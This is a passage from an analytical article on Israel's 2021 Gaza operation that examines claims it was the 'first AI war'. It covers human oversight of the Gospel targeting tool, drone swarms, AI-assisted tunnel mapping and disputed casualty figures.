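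### How much did people decide?

Since October 2023, commentators have disagreed about whether Gospel supports human judgement or produces targets in bulk. Mimran and his co-authors at the Lieber Institute call it a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard, and write that a commander must authorise every target. Mimran and Dahan have also called the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting, according to *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Critics quoted by the Lieber Institute call Gospel part of a "mass assassination factory". Opinio Juris points out that the IDF itself has spoken of producing targets on a large scale.

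Both can be right about the design, because a system can leave every decision to a person and still exist to produce targets in bulk. The disagreement is over whether the person has the time, information and willingness to reject a recommendation. The Lieber Institute article concedes that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, is hard to avoid in heavy fighting.

Time was probably not the main problem in 2021. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation in the later war took between three minutes and five hours. At five hours each, 17 targets a day would have taken 85 hours, which eleven analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. Even 100 a day would have needed about 63 analysts, and the directorate had hundreds of staff. But these figures leave out the recommendations that analysts rejected, and the IDF has not said how many there were. If analysts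 rejected nine in ten, the work would have been up to ten times greater.

In RUSI's commentary, Sylvia doubts that Gospel produced finished targets and thinks it more likely that the software marked areas of interest and people built the targets. To produce finished targets, the system would have had to weigh the reliability of every source and, reportedly, estimate civilian harm. The IDF has said that its goal is a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and an analyst's, but hasn't explained what happens when the two differ. An analyst who sees Gospel's recommendation first may come to agree with it because of that, and a match would then be poor evidence that the target is right.

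The former officials cited by The Washington Post were more worried about the information commanders received. An analyst could open a recommendation and see the intelligence behind it, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so a commander who was free to overrule Gospel might not have known that a finding came from it. An internal audit also found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and one system couldn't distinguish those conversations from talk about fruit.

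The newspaper reports that the debate over these weaknesses began years before October 2023, so at least some of the doubts probably applied to the software used in 2021. Yossi Sariel had taken command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, three months before the operation. He had written a book arguing that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in preparing targets, but the people who slowed the process also caught its errors.

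Accounts of the later war differ on what happened to the checks on these systems. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Others said that the army had cut the corroboration it required for Lavender's suggestions from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and a soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues had attacked people without any such corroboration. These accounts can all be true, because an officer can sign off on a target that nobody has checked. They don't show that the IDF relaxed its checks in 2021, when the fighting lasted less than two weeks and the target bank was full at the start.

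The Israeli historian Adam Raz, who has interviewed soldiers and commanders about Unit 8200's AI, calculated that the IDF was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the later bombing. At that pace, the 150 new targets a day that Ynetnews reported for the directorate would last 75 minutes. Most of the strikes must therefore have drawn on the existing bank, so we can infer little from the strike rate about how fast analysts were approving new targets.

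### Depth of Wisdom

Little is publicly known about Depth of Wisdom beyond its name. Ahronheim writes that it came out of Unit 8200's work on algorithms and that the IDF used it during the fighting. Two years later, Dolinko and Antebi listed it as one of three applications for analysing and distributing intelligence. They described what Alchemist and Gospel did, but called Depth of Wisdom only "classified".

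The Washington Post lists Depth of Wisdom and Alchemist among Unit 8200's other programs but doesn't describe either. Its reporters obtained documents and spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the unit's systems, so they may have confirmed the names independently. They may also have taken the names from earlier coverage, since the only listed program they describe as previously unreported is Flow, a tool for searching several datasets. The list doesn't show whether the IDF was still using Alchemist or Depth of Wisdom in 2024.

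## Whether this was the "first AI war"

Ahronheim's headline called the operation "the world's first AI war", but the senior officer she quoted called it only "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF". Later in 2021, The Jerusalem Post reported the label in a narrower form, as the first AI war "from Israel's perspective". A first for Israel is not necessarily a world first, because another army may have done the same thing earlier.

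### Three views of the claim

The IDF's case rests on speed and precision. Ahronheim reports that the military believed AI had shortened the fighting by gathering targets quickly, and that the data let the air force choose a munition to suit an apartment, a tunnel or a whole building. Antebi took a similar view in 2022, crediting the IDF with "exceptional results" against complex targets and a low rate of harm to civilians. But she traced the "first AI war" nickname to a mixture of air defences, weapons fired from a distance and intelligence systems. She asks in her title whether AI has triumphed over terrorism, and she thinks judging how much technology contributed to the success requires examining the failures as well as the successes.

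Antebi's answer remained mixed in December 2025. In Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, she answered "Yes and no" to whether AI is a superweapon, because people still have to add value and connect the systems. She also placed Israel "among the first" countries to use AI operationally, a weaker claim than the 2021 headline.

Sceptics doubt that anyone outside the IDF knows enough to use the label "first AI war". Sylvia's commentary for RUSI points out that Israel's claim produced headlines about an AI war although details of the systems were secret. Sylvia also questions the novelty, arguing that militaries have used computers for decades to process intelligence for targeting, and that a program that marks an area for an analyst to examine does the same thing faster.

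Critics care less about whether the technology was new than about what Israel did with it. Mhajne (2023), in *Israel's AI Revolution*, places the operation in a longer history that includes facial recognition at checkpoints in Hebron, and argues that AI can make violence easier by reducing Israel's human losses in war. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) considers how AI may affect the scale of destruction, rather than the general question of whether it leads to breaches of the law of war. Software that supplies more targets could increase the destruction even if a lawyer approved every strike.

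Talk of precision can also make force look more legitimate. A former senior IDF officer told The Jerusalem Post in 2025 that "AI and technology allow you to be more moral". The tools may make that possible, but the claim leaves out how much risk to civilians commanders chose to accept. Sylvia (2025), a sceptic about the technology, shares this concern in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, subtitled "Operational Efficiency at the Cost of Humanity".

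The dispute is almost entirely about finding and striking targets. The IDF's claims of a shorter and more precise war do not depend on Alchemist.

### Earlier uses of AI in war

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, entered service in 2011. It predicts where an incoming rocket will land, so its operators can ignore those heading for open ground. In May 2021 it intercepted 90 percent of the rockets heading for populated areas, according to Antebi. Israel had fought wars with AI long before 2021 if the term includes any software that makes such predictions in seconds. Under a narrower definition that covers only software that learns from examples, predicting where a rocket will land may not count, because its path can be calculated from physics.

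The stricter definition doesn't make 2021 the first case either. The Media Line reports that the American-led campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan used AI to a limited extent, mainly for intelligence analysis and drone operations. The IDF was also claiming wide use of AI by October 2017. *Artificial Intelligence Shapes the IDF in Ways Never Imagined* (Lappin, 2017) cites a lieutenant colonel as saying that AI affected every aspect of how the IDF operated, and adds that it was giving commanders recommendations on the battlefield. These claims are hard to reconcile with the official's statement to Ynetnews that the IDF first adopted machine learning in 2021, unless the 2017 systems followed hand-written rules or the official meant the first use in a full campaign.

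"First" can therefore only mean the first war in which AI mattered enough. One possible threshold comes from Lorber (2026), *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, which distinguishes limited integration of AI from making it a foundation of command, intelligence and operational planning. The 2021 operation meets this threshold in intelligence at most. People still chose the targets and ordered the strikes, and the air force attacked only about 100 of the 200 new "high-quality" targets. Those made up roughly 7 percent of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck.

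To test the claim properly, a historian would need records of which software contributed to each of the 1,500 targets struck, and the same records for the earlier American campaigns. Without them, it is plausible that 2021 was the IDF's first AI war, but the claim that it was the world's first is weak.

### The drone swarm

Reports that the IDF had used a drone swarm strengthened the impression of a new kind of war. The OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes "fully autonomous" drones that found and attacked targets without human intervention after launch.

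More detailed accounts contradict this and suggest that people decided what to attack. Each small quadcopter watched one patch of land in southern Gaza, according to a Times of Israel report republished by UAS Vision. When the swarm detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. A company of paratroopers operated the drones and flew more than 30 sorties. The trade publication Defense Update reports that the company assessed the targets at its command post and struck the ones it selected, all within minutes.

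It is less clear how far the drones directed their own flight. RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* calls them a "true drone swarm" that made collective decisions, but says little is known about the event. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told the Times of Israel that "swarm" covers very different abilities. An operator may fly one drone while four others copy it, or a lead drone may send others to particular streets without the operator knowing in real time. He was not sure that the 2021 attacks were the world's first by a swarm. The flight logs and strike records would show whether a person or the software assigned each drone its area, and who approved each attack.

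Defense Update also reports that the Torch 750 system combined the drones' observations with intercepted communications and other stored intelligence, and that tools for spotting anomalies could then point to hidden enemies in real time. This is close to Ahronheim's description of Alchemist and makes it more likely that the alerts appeared on Torch, though Defense Update doesn't mention Alchemist. Its account is also unreliable on dates, since it says the fighting began on 6 May and lasted 15 days.

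### What AI added to the mapping of the tunnels

The mapping of Hamas's tunnels is the best-documented achievement that the IDF credits partly to AI. Israel National News describes it as the result of years of intelligence gathering. Intelligence staff drew two maps of Gaza, one of the surface and one of the underground. Unit 9900 used AI to analyse images from drones and data from dedicated sensors, identified the relevant areas, and followed changes on the ground as Hamas dug. According to Ahronheim, the finished map included the tunnels' routes, depth and thickness, and the air force used it to plan its attack.

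AI may have directed analysts to the right places sooner, but the photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports had to exist first. The senior officer credited "years of work, out-of-the-box thinking" and cooperation between the intelligence division and units in the field. He did not say how much of the map depended on AI.

The IDF could now measure this by comparing its 2021 map with the many tunnels its ground forces have found in Gaza since October 2023. The comparison would show what share of the mapped tunnels existed and what share of the existing tunnels the map missed. To measure what the software added, the IDF could give analysts the same archive without the AI tools and score their map in the same way.

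Even a perfect map of the tunnel network wouldn't show that the strikes achieved their purpose. Military sources told Ahronheim that they knew almost everything about the network, but the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that the strikes damaged only around 40 percent of Hamas's underground command tunnels. The evidence against lasting damage to the rocket forces is stronger. Captain E. of the research division told Israel National News that Hamas would need many years to improve its rocket arrays. Less than two and a half years later, on 7 October 2023, militants fired more than 2,500 rockets, Fortune (2023) reported, compared with 670 on the heaviest day of the 2021 operation. Antebi gives 480 for that day in 2021, which would make the increase larger.

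### Did AI shorten the fighting?

Ahronheim reports that the military believed AI shortened the war, but gives no figures. The operation's length is poor evidence for this. It lasted eleven days, which is longer than Israel's eight-day operation in Gaza in 2012 and shorter than its roughly seven-week war there in 2014, and nobody called either of those an AI war.

Finding targets faster may not make a war shorter, either. It could if Israel had a fixed list of aims and achieved them sooner. But the senior officer praised the new targeting centre for letting the military fight "as long as it needs to", which is a reason to expect a longer war. Rockets continued to hit Israel throughout the campaign, as Frost & Sullivan note, so the fighting ended for some reason other than Hamas losing the ability to fire.

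Another possible explanation is that a shortage of targets helped to end the campaign. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* reports that the air force ran out of targets in 2021, as it had in 2014. But the newspaper relies on Sylvia, who said the IDF responded to such shortages by creating a target bank for the next war. That fits 2014 better, because the IDF already had a targeting directorate by 2019.

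The most useful evidence would be the minutes of the Israeli cabinet's discussions of the ceasefire. They might show which aims ministers thought the military had met by 20 May, and whether the new targets helped meet those aims sooner or gave ministers a reason to continue fighting.

### The deaths in Gaza

The death toll rose after the ceasefire as rescuers recovered bodies and investigators checked names. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, published figures from the UN human rights office on the last day of the fighting, in *Escalation in the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and Israel*, and again at the end of the month, in its *Protection of Civilians Report* (2021). OCHA's November overview (2021) gave 261 deaths, the total Mhajne later used. That total includes indirect deaths, such as heart attacks and falls while running from an attack.

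Two other counts cover only people killed by Israeli forces. The Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research centre, checked 262 names against Palestinian sources. Al Mezan, a Palestinian human rights group, published a count with two partner organisations.

| Date in 2021 | Source | Deaths | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | OCHA | 242 | 66 children; at least 129 civilians |
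| 27 May | Gaza health ministry, in Ahronheim | 243 | 66 children and teenagers |
| 31 May | OCHA | 256 | 66 children |
| 22 June | Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center | 236 by Israeli attacks | 114 members of armed organisations |
| November | OCHA | 261 | 67 children; 130 civilians, 64 members of armed groups, 67 of unknown status |
| Not given | Al Mezan | 240 by Israeli forces | 151 civilians; 59 children |

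The Israeli centre also attributed at least 21 deaths to Palestinian rockets that fell inside Gaza.

The number of fighters killed is more disputed than the total. Ahronheim gives the IDF's figure as more than 150 in one passage and more than 100 in another. The Israeli centre's 114 includes 25 members of Fatah, and the centre says it could not determine how many of them fought. Excluding them leaves 89, or 38 percent of the 236. Yahya Sinwar said 90, and Al Mezan's figures leave 89 people who were not civilians. These counts may not refer to the same people, but their agreement makes about 90 a reasonable estimate. Even if all 67 people of unknown status in the UN's count were fighters, the total would be 131, so 150 is too high.

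None of these totals shows whether AI spared civilians. The number of deaths depends on how many strikes Israel carried out, where, with which bombs and after what warnings. AI could have made each strike safer for civilians and still have increased the total killed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army without AI carries out 1,000 strikes and kills 15 civilians per 100 strikes, or 150 in all. With AI it kills only 12 per 100 but finds enough targets for 1,500 strikes, and 180 civilians die. Both Antebi's claim of a low rate of harm and the critics' complaint about the scale of destruction would then be correct.

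A strike on the right target can also kill civilians. Ahronheim writes that the strike on Bassem Issa, a Hamas brigade commander in a tunnel near six schools, killed none. A day earlier, Israel had bombed the home of Iyad Sharir, who commanded Hamas's anti-tank units in Gaza, killing him, his wife and his 15-year-old daughter, according to the Israeli centre's list. Sharir may be the anti-tank commander whom the IDF later said AI had helped it to target, though no source confirms this.

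The tunnel strikes raise the same problem. The Israeli centre reports that two buildings collapsed because Hamas had dug a tunnel beneath them. Knowing a tunnel's exact depth from a map is not enough to predict whether the houses above will stand after a bomb hits the tunnel.

A useful study would need a record of every strike showing whether software had proposed the target, how many civilian deaths the planners expected, and how many people died. It could then compare strikes made with and without AI on similar targets in similar neighbourhoods, and count separately the strikes that would not have happened without AI. The IDF has not published such a record.

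### The label in later wars

Some later coverage applied the label "first AI war" to the next war in Gaza rather than the 2021 operation. On 22 October 2023, two weeks into that war, CTech ran the headline "This is probably the first AI war", according to a footnote in *JUSTICE*. Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* likewise treats it as the IDF's first chance to use AI tools in combat, although a senior intelligence official had told Ynetnews in 2021 that that year's operation was an AI war.

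In 2025 the former senior officer who spoke to The Jerusalem Post applied the title "first AI war" to the whole conflict Israel was then fighting, in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran. He had been one of the architects of the IDF's digital transformation, so he presumably knew what the military had used in 2021. He said that the IDF found 400 new targets on some days, and that AI drove 80 percent of its strikes during the ground war in Lebanon. A Unit 8200 commander credited data science with 450 targets in 2021, which would be 30 percent of the 1,500 struck. The officer didn't define "AI-driven", so the two percentages may measure different things.

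The label was applied again in March 2026, this time to the campaign against Iran. Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* calls the campaign both "the IDF's first AI war" and perhaps "the first real AI war". The article acknowledges that AI played a role in earlier conflicts but argues that the IDF had never had such powerful technology, noting that modern generative AI appeared only in late 2022. Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* adds that the campaign was the first for Bina, the IDF's new AI division.

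These later uses show that "AI war" has no agreed threshold, and that officers and journalists tend to set it at whatever the newest systems can do. They are not evidence that the IDF invented its account of 2021. By the standards of 2026, the 2021 operation looks like an early trial of machine learning in intelligence work. To settle which war came first, commentators would have to choose a threshold, such as AI contributing to at least half of all strikes, before looking at the candidates, and then apply it to each war's records.
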